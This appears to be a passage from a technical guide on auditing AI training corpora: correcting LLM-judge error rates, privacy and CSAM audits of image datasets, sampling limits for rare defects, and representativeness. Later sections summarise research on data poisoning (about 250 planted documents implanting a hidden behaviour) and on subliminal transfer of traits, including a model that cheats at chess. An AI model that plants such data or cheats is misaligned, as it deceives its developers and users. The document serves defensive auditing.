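| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Rogan and Gladen's formula divides by J, so at a J of 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of about eleven points in the corrected estimate. In biology, each judge was also far better at marking one model's answers than the other's, so a correction based on a judge's accuracy on one set of answers would be badly wrong for the other. In one such comparison, Fiedler got a confident result that favored the worse model. For a corpus, the inspector should be measured separately on each language or source, since a model that judges English news well may do poorly on Slovak shop pages.

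Many researchers skip the correction. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured the consequences by having 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 social science tasks, then testing 2,361 hypotheses with those labels. The largest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and a small one about half the time. Careful prompts did not prevent this, and the risk of a wrong conclusion was not correlated with how much human experts agreed on a task. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the risk was about 20 percent.

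### Using people to correct the model

A checker can combine the two kinds of labels. A model labels a very large number of documents, people label a random subset of the same documents, and the difference between the two on the subset corrects the model's total:

corrected rate = model's rate on all documents + (people's rate on the subset − model's rate on the subset)

Suppose a model flags 5.45 percent of a million documents as defective. People then read a random 1,000 of them and find 48 defective, while the model had flagged 53 of the same 1,000. The corrected defect rate is 5.45 + (4.8 − 5.3) = 4.95 percent.

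Angelopoulos and colleagues named this method *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. Its estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased, because the model's average error on a random subset is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all the documents. The checker doesn't need to know the model's sensitivity or specificity.

The gain is in precision. The margin of an ordinary sample depends on how much the documents differ from each other. The margin of the corrected estimate depends mainly on d, the share of documents on which the model and the people disagree:

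standard error ≈ √( d / n )

If 5 percent of documents are defective and a model has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, the model misses 0.5 percent of all documents and wrongly flags 0.95 percent, so the disagreement rate d is 1.45 percent. Combining the model's labels with 1,000 human labels gives a margin of ±0.75 points, compared with ±1.35 points for the human labels alone. Without the model, people would have to read about 3,300 documents to reach the same margin.

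For rare defects, the correction can widen the margin of error. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, the same model disagrees with the people on 1 percent of documents, nearly always because of a false alarm, and the margin would be about three times as wide as without the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that prevents this by multiplying the model's labels by a factor λ. When λ is 1, the checker uses the model in full, and when λ is 0, only the human labels count. In this example, the best value is about 0.08, which makes the margin only 4 percent narrower than with human labels alone. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), if a model's labels are uninformative, the checker needs as many human labels as in an ordinary sample.

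Stratifying the subset so that people read a larger share of the documents that the model flagged is more efficient. If people read 500 flagged documents and 500 that the model passed, the standard error at a defect rate of 0.1 percent is about half that of a simple random sample of 1,000. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the documents that the model passed. If people find no defects in the 500 they read, up to 0.6 percent of the passed documents could still be defective, six times the true rate for the whole corpus.

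### When the correction fails

Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as the truth. This is a fair assumption for some defects, but people often disagree. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025), 15 people graded the educational value of 511 web documents from 0 to 5, with three of them grading each document. At least two of the three agreed on 78.5 percent of the documents, and on a few the grades were more than three points apart. These graders had been trained. In an earlier trial without training, some graders misunderstood the task despite written guidelines.

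Better training for checkers can remove misunderstandings, but some disagreements are about what a word means. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that people who disagree about whether text is toxic or hateful often understand the terms differently, and that neither is mistaken. The defect rate then depends on whose definition the checker adopts. Sometimes applying the definition requires information that the document doesn't contain, and *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that even an expert can't assign a true label in that case. For instance, a photograph rarely shows whether the people in it agreed to its publication.

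If experts can settle the disputed cases, it helps to add their rulings as a third layer of labels. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have experts rule on a random subset of the documents that ordinary readers have labelled. These rulings are used to correct the readers' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In their simulations, the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and the errors were 10 to 17 percent smaller than with the expert rulings alone. The experts can concentrate on documents that split the readers, but they also have to see some on which the readers agreed, to catch cases in which both readers made the same mistake.

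The correction also fails when people and models miss the same defects. Suppose 5 percent of documents are defective, but in two fifths of these the defect is a plausible false statement that neither the model nor the readers recognise. The corrected estimate will be close to 3 percent, and labelling more documents will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. In their simulations, Chew and Williams include documents that are hard for both people and models, but their method handles these only because the experts are always right. They also say that, for subjective questions, the "truth" is the label the experts' procedure would produce.

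Checking errors sometimes come from outside the model. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The system's quality check passed all 100 test conversations, but human readers confirmed 23 defects in them. Rogan and Gladen's formula can't recover the true rate when the flagged share is zero. Human labels on a random subset could still give an estimate, because the check would flag nothing in the subset or the rest, and the estimate would be the rate people found in the subset.

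The model had written down many of the problems, noting a suspected bug in 125 conversations from a set of 220. Its instructions had no category for mistakes such as ignoring a customer's confirmation, so it filed nearly all of these under "brand voice". The final pass or fail depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on the model's scores. Running some known defects through the whole system would have exposed the fault, and a corpus checker can run the same test before trusting a count of zero.

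### Personal data in CommonPool

An unreliable detector can still support claims about a dataset if people confirm what it finds, as in Hong and colleagues' privacy audit of CommonPool. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 12.8 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion image-text pairs in April 2025 and ran Microsoft's Presidio, a program that looks for personal information, on the captions and the text inside the images. Presidio reported names in 1.3 million captions and 3.3 million images, and bank or card details in about 3,000 places. Many of these were false alarms, such as random strings of digits, so the team counted an item only after a person had looked at it. The confirmed items included credit cards, passports and driving licences.

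To find résumés, the researchers searched the text in the images for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". Of the 3,634 matching images they could download, 805 showed a legible résumé that was not an obvious fake. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés with at least three details that matched a public profile or news article.

To protect privacy, CommonPool's curators ran a face detector over the images so that the download program could blur the faces. Hong and colleagues audited this measure by running a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition reported a face in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none. People checked all 1,445 and found 854 with human faces, 357 with drawings or cartoons, and 234 with no face at all.

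| | Résumés | Images with unblurred faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random items searched | 12.8 million | 100,000 |
| Candidates from software | 3,634 | 1,445 |
| Confirmed by people | 168 | 854 |
| Scaled up to 12.8 billion | 168,000 | 109 million |
| 95 percent interval | 136,000 to 200,000 | 100 to 119 million |

The intervals are a little wider than usual because the researchers made several estimates at once and adjusted for the greater chance that at least one interval would miss the true value. Their headline figures, at least 136,000 résumés and at least 100 million images with unblurred faces, are the lower ends of the intervals.

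Even the upper ends may be too low. When people reject every false alarm, the second term of the flagged-share formula disappears and what remains is

confirmed share = p × sensitivity

Sensitivity is at most 1, so the confirmed share can't be higher than the true share, apart from sampling error. The interval allows for sampling error but not for what the software missed. The résumé search probably missed a lot, because the keywords were English and programs that read text in images make mistakes. Hong and colleagues also dropped 637 of the 805 real-looking résumés in their sample because they found no matching online profile. Scaling up all 805 would give an estimate of about 805,000. A search of the captions produced some 14,000 further candidates, too many for them to check.

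The count of faces leaves out every face that both detectors missed, as well as images in which the curators' detector found some faces but not all. Rekognition found more faces than the curators' detector in about 3,000 images, but people checked only the 1,445 in which the curators' detector had found none. The two detectors probably miss many of the same faces, because the unblurred faces were smaller and darker than the blurred ones, and such faces are hard for any detector. If Rekognition caught only half of the faces that the curators' detector missed, the true figure would be about 220 million images. People could have estimated how many faces both detectors missed by checking a few thousand random images that neither had flagged.

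The face figure is less certain for someone who downloads the collection today, because 21.4 percent of the links had stopped working by April 2025. If all 100,000 test images had downloaded, a user who fetched CommonPool that month would have received about 86 million images with unblurred faces, and the other 23 million would have been behind dead links.

### A language-model agent in the Slovak web

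Šuppa and colleagues had a language model write rules for finding defects instead of judging documents one by one. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 5 with eleven search and counting tools, explored the Slovak part of FineWeb2 and could read at most 300 documents per run. Its instructions did not name any types of defect. When it found a suspicious group of pages, it wrote a database rule that selected them, for example all pages on two free hosting services. An ordinary program then applied all the rules to the 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds. Each of the three runs cost less than $3, while having the model classify every document once would have cost between $12,000 and $90,000.

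The runs produced seven different rules. A native speaker then read a random sample of the pages each rule had picked out, mixed with random pages from the whole corpus, without knowing which was which. A page counted as defective if it was junk or not properly Slovak.

| What the rule selects | Share of the corpus | Defective pages among those read |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free hosting services | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
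| Adult spam made of random words | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam made of keywords | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Supposed machine-translated farm | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Network of adult "doorway" pages | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Random pages, for comparison | 100% | 2 of 25 |

The speaker's labels support six of the seven rules. The seventh targets a supposed translation farm, but pages from it were no worse than random ones, and the researchers released the rule with a warning. Without the speaker's labels, that rule would have looked as convincing as the others.

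The last of the seven rules shows that automated inspectors can all make the same mistake. It selects pages that three language-identification programs all label as Czech, yet barely half of the pages read were defective. In a trial run, the agent had reported that a likely cause was informal Slovak typed without accents, which all three programs label as Czech.

The content farm had passed FineWeb2's own filters because its pages look like fluent Slovak to the language filter and are not near-copies of each other. Even under much stricter limits, 87 percent of them would have passed. Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model 300 random documents and no tools, and it also proposed a rule for the farm. The most successful of the simpler strategies had the model read the 300 documents with the lowest language scores. It led to four confirmed rules for about $1, while each run of the agent led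 to two or three. Only the agent counted exactly how many documents each rule selects.

These results don't give a defect rate for Slovak FineWeb2. The speaker's labels show how often a page selected by the rules is bad, but not how many bad pages the rules miss. Only the 25 random pages help estimate that, and since two of them had defects, the rate for the whole corpus could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 percent. There was only one reader, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed, and the reader's definition of junk became clearer partway through the work. The reader also labelled only 255 of the 358 pages drawn. Labelling 300 random pages would have given the overall rate to within about 3 points, including defects that the rules missed.

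## Rare defects, and harms that no single document shows

A random sample of 300 pages is enough to show that about a tenth of a corpus is junk, but it will almost certainly miss a defect that occurs on one page in a million. Some defects that rare still matter. Even one illegal image is unacceptable, and a few hundred planted documents can change how a model behaves.

### When random sampling stops being practical

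Suppose that D of the N documents in a corpus are defective and inspectors read n documents at random. Each defective document escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all D of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᴰ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for n gives the number of documents to read for a 95 percent chance of including at least one defective one:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D))

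The table applies the formula to a corpus of a billion documents.

| Defective documents | Documents to read | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 3,000 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 million | 0.3% |
| 250 | 11.9 million | 1.2% |
| 10 | 259 million | 26% |
| 1 | 950 million | 95% |

When D is above about a hundred, n is close to 3N/D, the rule of three again. One person reading nonstop at a page a minute would need almost 23 years to read 11.9 million pages. A check of 4,000 items, the sample size in China's standard, has about one chance in a thousand of including any of the 250.

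Choosing each document based on what earlier ones contained doesn't help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a lower limit on the reading required that holds even for checkers who do this. Suppose a checker wants to rule out 250 or more defective documents in a billion, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly accepting such a corpus and a 5 percent risk of failing one with no defects. When the corpus has no defects, any such procedure must read at least 3.6 million documents on average (0.9 × N/250, where N is the corpus size). Random sampling needs about three times that. The proof assumes that the defective documents could be anywhere, so a checker can do better only by knowing something about where they are or what they look like.

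Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden behaviour, but 100 were not (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens in the largest model's corpus.

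If the same number of documents can do harm however large the corpus is, a random sample of a given size becomes less likely to include them as the corpus grows. The next table assumes 1,000 tokens per document in both test corpora.

| Corpus | Documents | 250 documents are one in | Documents to read for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the study, 12 billion tokens | 12 million | 48,000 | 143,000 |
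| Largest model in the study, 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 1 million | 3.1 million |
| Olmo 3 mix, 5.9 trillion tokens | 3.87 billion | 15 million | 46 million |

The last row is only arithmetic. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models no larger than 13 billion parameters, so 250 may not be the right number for a model trained on trillions of tokens. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But a percentage limit is still unsuitable for this kind of defect, because a limit of 0.1 percent would allow 3.87 million planted documents in the Olmo 3 mix.

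### Comparing every item with a list

A computer can check the whole corpus against an existing list of bad items, without sampling. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. LAION, a German non-profit, published it, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

David Thiel, who led the study, recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that in 2023 an outsider told the Stanford Internet Observatory about problematic content in the collection. The researchers suspected child sexual abuse material and did not draw a random sample. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), they searched more than 32 million entries, focusing on images that LAION's own classifier had tagged as unsafe. They submitted these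 to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Unlike a cryptographic hash, this fingerprint changes little when an image is resized or recompressed.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, also matched cryptographic hashes and looked for images similar to known ones, which produced candidates that were on no list. Nobody on the team viewed the material, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The researchers thought 1,008 was a significant undercount.

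LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023 and published a cleaned version the following August. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) reports that LAION compared the fingerprints of all its images with 16.2 million from the Canadian Centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, or 0.000038 percent of the total, including the 1,008. If there were no others, a random sample of 32 million entries would have included about twelve of them. Thiel's team found many times more in a search of the same size because it searched entries that were more likely to contain such images.

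A comparison with a list can find only what is on the list. The Canadian fingerprints matched 1,129 links, the British ones 18 and Thiel's 1,714, with some overlap. The two large lists therefore account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, and at least 1,089 were found only through Thiel's much shorter list. Part of the reason may be that LAION compared exact fingerprints, which miss altered copies that PhotoDNA would recognise. LAION says that its count refutes estimates of many thousands of links, but it does so only for images that the organisations already knew about.

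LAION words its main claim more carefully, calling the new version free of links to suspected material known to its partners as of July 2024. A full scan can support this claim because it is limited to a specific list and date. LAION also concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough, and it removed a further 65 million entries flagged by both its classifier and a keyword search. Nearly all of these were probably harmless, but removing 1.1 percent of a collection to catch some unlisted images is reasonable for a defect this serious.

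### Full examination, and the difference between error and fraud

The PCAOB expects auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, not only the largest entries in an account. Auditors add the errors in those items directly to the total, then project the errors in the sample onto the rest of the account.

Suppose inspectors fully examine 2 million pages of a billion-page corpus, perhaps because those pages come from sites that anyone can edit, and find 300 planted pages. They also read 2,995 random pages from the other 998 million and find none, which limits the defect rate there to 0.1 percent, or 998,000 pages. The upper bound for the whole corpus is therefore 998,300 planted pages. Projecting the 300 onto the whole corpus would give 150,000, which is meaningless because the inspectors chose those 2 million pages for being unusually risky.

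The example also shows that the random sample contributes little against planted pages. Most of the protection comes from examining the right sites in full, and choosing them requires knowing how someone would get bad material into the corpus. Software can do much of the searching. It helped Hong's team find 168 résumés among 12.8 million CommonPool items, which were far too many for people to read.

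According to the PCAOB, auditors should consider the nature and cause of misstatements as well as their size, and discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader response than discovering an error. The same distinction makes sense for a corpus. If a sample of 4,000 documents includes one with garbled characters, the checker can count it and estimate how many the whole corpus contains. If the sample includes one that somebody planted, that estimate is the least important part of the response, because the same person may have planted others, probably in places the filters don't reach.

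A checker who finds a planted document should therefore search the whole corpus for its wording, its website and other pages that appeared at about the same time. An exact search takes little effort compared with reading. The checker should also find out what weakness in the filters let the document through, since it affects every other document they processed.

### Sampling what the filter passed

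Most corpora have already been filtered before anyone checks them, and developers often cite what the filter caught to support their claims. But the number of bad documents the filter missed cannot be determined from the ones it flagged.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this with a simple argument. Imagine two corpora with identical flagged documents. The filter passed only sound documents in one and only defective documents in the other. Someone who reads only flagged documents sees the same thing in both cases and has to report the same upper limit on the number of misses. A limit that is true of both corpora can't be lower than the total number of documents passed, so it gives no information about how many were missed.

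The remedy is to sample the documents that the filter passes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a filter that searches 100,000 sentences for a topic, flags 30,000 and passes 70,000. Their paper is about finding relevant sentences, but the arithmetic is the same for a filter that looks for defects.

1. Inspectors read 300 random sentences from the 70,000 and find no defects. With 97.5 percent confidence, the filter missed at most 853.
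2. They read 500 random sentences from the 30,000 and find 100 defects. With 97.5 percent confidence, the flagged pile contains at least 4,983.
3. The filter's sensitivity is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85.3 percent. The two 2.5 percent risks add up to at most 5 percent, so this holds with 95 percent confidence.

The result depends heavily on the first step.

| Defects among the 300 passed sentences | Most the filter could have missed | Sensitivity is at least |
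|---|---|---|
| 0 | 853 | 85.3% |
| 1 | 1,287 | 79.4% |
| 2 | 1,668 | 74.9% |

Sampling only the sentences the filter passed also saves some reading. Inspectors would have to read about 431 sentences instead of 300 to reach the same limit on misses with a random sample of all 100,000. The saving grows as the filter passes less of the corpus.

For a common defect such as spam, the method works as well on a billion documents as on 100,000, because the number of flagged documents grows along with the number the filter could have missed. It fails for rare defects. Suppose a filter flags 250 planted documents in a billion, and a random sample of 300 documents that it passed contains none. Up to 12 million more could still be among the documents that passed, so the filter may have caught almost all of the planted documents or almost none.

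If inspectors find a document that the filter missed, a developer will sensibly use it to improve the filter, but the same sample can't then certify the improved version. If the sample contains two misses, for example, a new keyword that catches both will leave none in the sample, even if the filter still misses hundreds of other documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require a fresh sample for each new version, unless the checker planned for several rounds in advance.

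### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

Lists, searches and samples are all used to find individual documents that have something wrong with them. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data in which no document has anything wrong with it, which they called *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with a certain animal and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and separators, so an inspector reading every remaining list would have found no mention of the animal. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction, and trained on 10,000 of these lists. The researchers then asked it 50 questions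 about its preferences, such as its favourite animal, 100 times each. In one setting, 50 percent of the student's answers mentioned wolves, compared with 9 percent before training.

Preferences for animals are harmless, and a simple instruction can produce them. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried more complicated traits.

| The teacher's trait | What the student trained on | Student | Original model |
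|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters in a text correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% correct |
| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | 90,000 number sequences | French in 23.5% of such cases | – |
| Cheats in a chess game that it can't win fairly | 100,000 number sequences | Cheats in 58.3% of games | 10.9% |

The student never answered in French when the name was male. In the chess test, students that trained on numbers from an ordinary model, or from a randomly altered one, cheated in at most 7.3 percent of games. So the cheating teacher's numbers must have contained something that the others did not.

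The trait can also last for several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the first one generated, and repeated this until they had ten generations. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6 percent of its answers and the tenth in 21.1 percent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that precedes each conversation, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-preferring teachers. A test of the finished model can therefore miss a trait that would appear under a slightly different prompt. The researchers chose two of their three teachers because much of their output passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

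Hidden preferences can also pass between models through *reinforcement learning*, in which a student model tries out answers and learns from the scores that a judge gives them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge model's hidden preference could reach the student through the scores alone. The transfer disappeared when they removed the differences in score between judges.

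How much of this applies to web corpora is uncertain. Nief and colleagues think the effect is a fragile product of LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. The effect varied with the size of the addition, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and nearly disappeared when the instruction before the questions differed from the one used in training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with low-rank methods like LoRA, although they regard this as part of how it works.

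The student and teacher usually have to start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, though Vo and colleagues cite one study in which a trait passed between different kinds of model through ordinary text. The French and chess results also depended on more than the teacher's text, because the students trained on the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely next tokens, which web pages don't include. Text alone was enough for letter counting.

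These experiments differ greatly from training all the weights of a new model on a crawl written by millions of people and many different models. Training a model on data written by its predecessor alone is much closer, and Musk's plan for Grok to rewrite its training data could be an example. The danger is also broader than subliminal learning. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

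No sampling plan can catch a trait of this kind, because every document is sound and the defect rate is zero. The checker needs to know which model wrote the data and what that model was like, and somebody has to test the model that trained on it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for cases in which nobody knows what trait to look for. The method trains separate copies of the original model on datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks. Each copy's weights change in a way that depends on its task, but the teacher's trait should change all of them in a similar way. The method finds the change that is most consistent between the copies, then exaggerates it until the model starts to talk about the trait unprompted.

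The method recovered animal preferences without any information about them, and removing the change it found suppressed these preferences while barely affecting the model's other abilities. But it always returns some direction, even when no trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several datasets known to come from the same teacher, which someone with a mixed web crawl doesn't have.

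### Random errors and systematic errors

Unrelated changes tend to cancel out, while consistent ones add up. Egan and colleagues rely on this, and it is also why two corpora with the same defect rate can affect a model very differently.

As a simplified picture, suppose each of n documents pushes some quantity in the model up or down at random. If the pushes have a typical size s, their total has a typical size of s√n. If each document also adds a small push b in the same direction, those pushes total bn. When b is a hundredth of s, the constant pushes overtake the random ones after 10,000 documents. After a million documents, the random pushes total about 1,000s and the constant ones 10,000s, although the constant push is almost invisible in any single document.

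Blank and colleagues observed something like this in real models. When they trained a model on a teacher's output, the updates had a small but consistent component in the direction of the teacher's trait, which built up into the trait over the course of training. This depended on the training algorithm. It happened with an algorithm that rescales the updates for each parameter separately, but with plain gradient descent, the simplest kind, a few very large updates outweighed the component. Training therefore does not always cancel random errors or preserve systematic ones.

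The same contrast applies to factual errors. Suppose 1,000 pages give a scientist's year of birth and 100 of them are wrong. If the mistakes are random and spread evenly over 20 years, each wrong year appears on about five pages and the right one on 900. A model that learned these proportions exactly would give any particular wrong year about 0.5 percent of the time. If all 100 pages copied the same mistake from one encyclopedia, the model would give that wrong year 10 percent of the time. An inspector who counts defective pages would report 10 percent in both cases. For an obscure person, the copied mistake may be on most of the pages, and the model will probably repeat it.

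The same is true of missing documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that when a filter wrongly drops documents at random, the main loss is usually precision, but when it drops them because of their content, the remaining data may no longer represent the whole. A developer who loses 5 percent of pages at random can usually replace them by crawling more, but if the lost pages include every page in a certain dialect, crawling more with the same filter will not recover any of them.

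Inspectors should record what is wrong with each defective document, the direction of any error, and where the document came from. Suppose they find ten wrong prices in a sample. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all ten would go the same way is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2 percent. Ten prices that are all too low suggest a common cause, such as an extraction program that drops the last digit. Correcting that program could fix every such price in the corpus, including those on pages that nobody sampled.

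## Checking a claim that the corpus is representative

A sample of a corpus cannot reveal what was left out of the corpus. For example, it can show that 3 percent of the documents are in Welsh, but not how much Welsh writing is missing. Checking whether a corpus is representative therefore requires outside information about whatever it is supposed to represent.

### What "representative" can mean

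In 1979, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected examples of the phrase "representative sample" from scientific and other writing and found six different meanings. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found the same meanings in recent work on AI. The table applies these meanings to a web corpus.

| Meaning | What it would say about a corpus | What a checker would need |
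|---|---|---|
| Praise without evidence | "Our data are representative" | Nothing can test it |
| No selective forces | Nothing favoured some pages over others | The crawler's rules and a list of sites that block it |
| A miniature | Each kind of text has the same share as in the target population | Outside figures for every share |
| Typical | The documents are like the average one | A definition of the average |
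| Every kind included | Each relevant kind of text appears | A list of the kinds |
| A named sampling method | Someone drew the documents by a stated procedure | A record of the draw |

Some papers still praise their data as representative without giving evidence. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote a 2021 dataset paper that describes its Wikipedia passages as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". Most developers who use the word probably mean that the corpus is a miniature of a larger population. The statistician Anders Kiaer had the same idea when he proposed representative sampling to an international meeting in 1895.

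Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that a miniature cannot match its original in every respect, because it would have to match every combination of traits as well as each trait separately. With 32 yes-or-no traits there are 4.3 billion combinations, more than there are documents in the Olmo 3 mix. A claim that a corpus is representative therefore has to name the traits it covers. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) similarly notes that a sample can be representative on one parameter but not on another.

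In 1934, Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. Auditors use the word similarly, and the PCAOB applies it to samples drawn so that every item has a chance of selection. A thousand documents drawn at random from a corpus can be representative in this sense, but the corpus itself can't, because nobody drew it at random from anything. The difference matters because a random sample also tends to resemble its source on traits that nobody has checked. Margaret Hogg, an early advocate of random sampling, argued that only a random sample allows someone to reason from the traits they have tested to those they cannot test. A web corpus that matches a census on age and region could still differ from it on religion or income.

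### Representative of whom, or of what

A corpus can closely match one target population and differ greatly from another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites, which account for 95 percent of page loads in Google's Chrome browser. About half are mainly in English, followed by Japanese and Spanish with about 6 percent each. A corpus that is half English therefore resembles these websites in its share of English, but not the world's population, since far fewer than half of all people speak English.

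Even "the popular web" is ambiguous, since adult sites are 20.3 percent of the thousand most visited sites and 3.7 percent of the top million. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) compared security flaws on a list of popular domains with those on the hosts in Common Crawl. The results differed so much that a sample of popular domains would have been misleading about the Common Crawl hosts.

| Target population | Source of outside figures | Main difficulty |
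|---|---|---|
| The people of a country | Census | Some people write far more than others, and some write nothing |
| Speakers of a language | Census or language survey | Counts of speakers don't show how much text exists |
| All public web pages | A second crawl, or a registry of domains | No complete list exists |
| Pages that people visit | Browser statistics | They leave out people who use other browsers |
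| A system's future users | The developer's plans | The users may turn out to be different |

Most people mean the third target when they call Common Crawl representative, and it is probably the hardest to check. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), nobody can list the whole web, and no public collection of web pages supports a true random sampling design. Common Crawl's published statistics don't solve this problem. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) notes that they count addresses, hosts and languages without modelling what the crawl is a sample of. Browser statistics are also incomplete. Few people in China use Chrome, so Chinese pages are much rarer in the list of the top million than on the web.

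Article 10 of the EU AI Act specifies the population that training data for high-risk systems should represent. Developers of general-purpose models have to choose that population themselves, and if they don't, a claim that their corpus is representative can't be checked.

### How missing documents distort the result

The size of the coverage error depends on how much of the target population is missing and how different the missing part is. Let m be the missing share, P₁ the rate of some trait among the items that the corpus covers, and P₂ the rate among the missing ones. The true rate is (1 − m)P₁ + mP₂. Subtracting this from P₁, the rate that the corpus shows, gives

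bias = P₁ − (1 − m)P₁ − mP₂ = m × (P₁ − P₂)

Suppose a corpus is meant to represent all the texts that speakers of a language have published, but 40 percent of those texts are missing. If 50 percent of the included texts are in the standard dialect but only 20 percent of the missing ones are, the bias is 0.4 × (50 − 20), or 12 points, and the true share is 38 percent.

Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, applied the formula to a US telephone survey with 402,578 usable responses to calculate how far the results would have been off if only internet users had taken part. Fifteen percent of adults had not used the internet in the previous 30 days.

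| Trait | Internet users | Everyone else | Difference | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or poor health | 14.8% | 38.2% | −23.4 | −3.5 |
| Smokes | 15.4% | 19.7% | −4.3 | −0.7 |
| Binge drinks | 18.6% | 9.0% | +9.6 | +1.4 |

The same people are missing in every row, but the bias is five times as large for health as for smoking. A dataset can be more representative for one trait than for another, so representativeness has to be measured separately for each trait.

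Leaving people out can also be nearly harmless. When Pew Research Center (2015) compared its full surveys with the answers of internet users alone, only nine of 406 questions differed by five points or more, and over two-thirds differed by one point or less. But the missing group was small. A web corpus usually lacks a much larger part of its target, and the likely size of the difference is unknown.

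A checker who knows the missing share but not P₂, the rate in the missing part, can still give a range for the true rate, since P₂ must be between 0 and 100 percent. If 40 percent of the target is missing and the rate in the corpus is 50 percent, the true rate is between 30 and 70 percent. If the corpus holds only a tenth of its target, the range widens to 5 to 95 percent, which gives almost no information.

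### Why size does not make up for selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the bias in a form that makes it possible to compare a large collection with a random sample. Let G be 1 for each item in the target population that has the trait and 0 for each one that doesn't. Let R be 1 for each item that the corpus contains and 0 for the others. The average of R is then f, the share of the target that the corpus holds. The average of G within the corpus equals the average of R × G over the whole target, divided by f. So

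error = average(R × G) / f − average(G) = [average(R × G) − f × average(G)] / f

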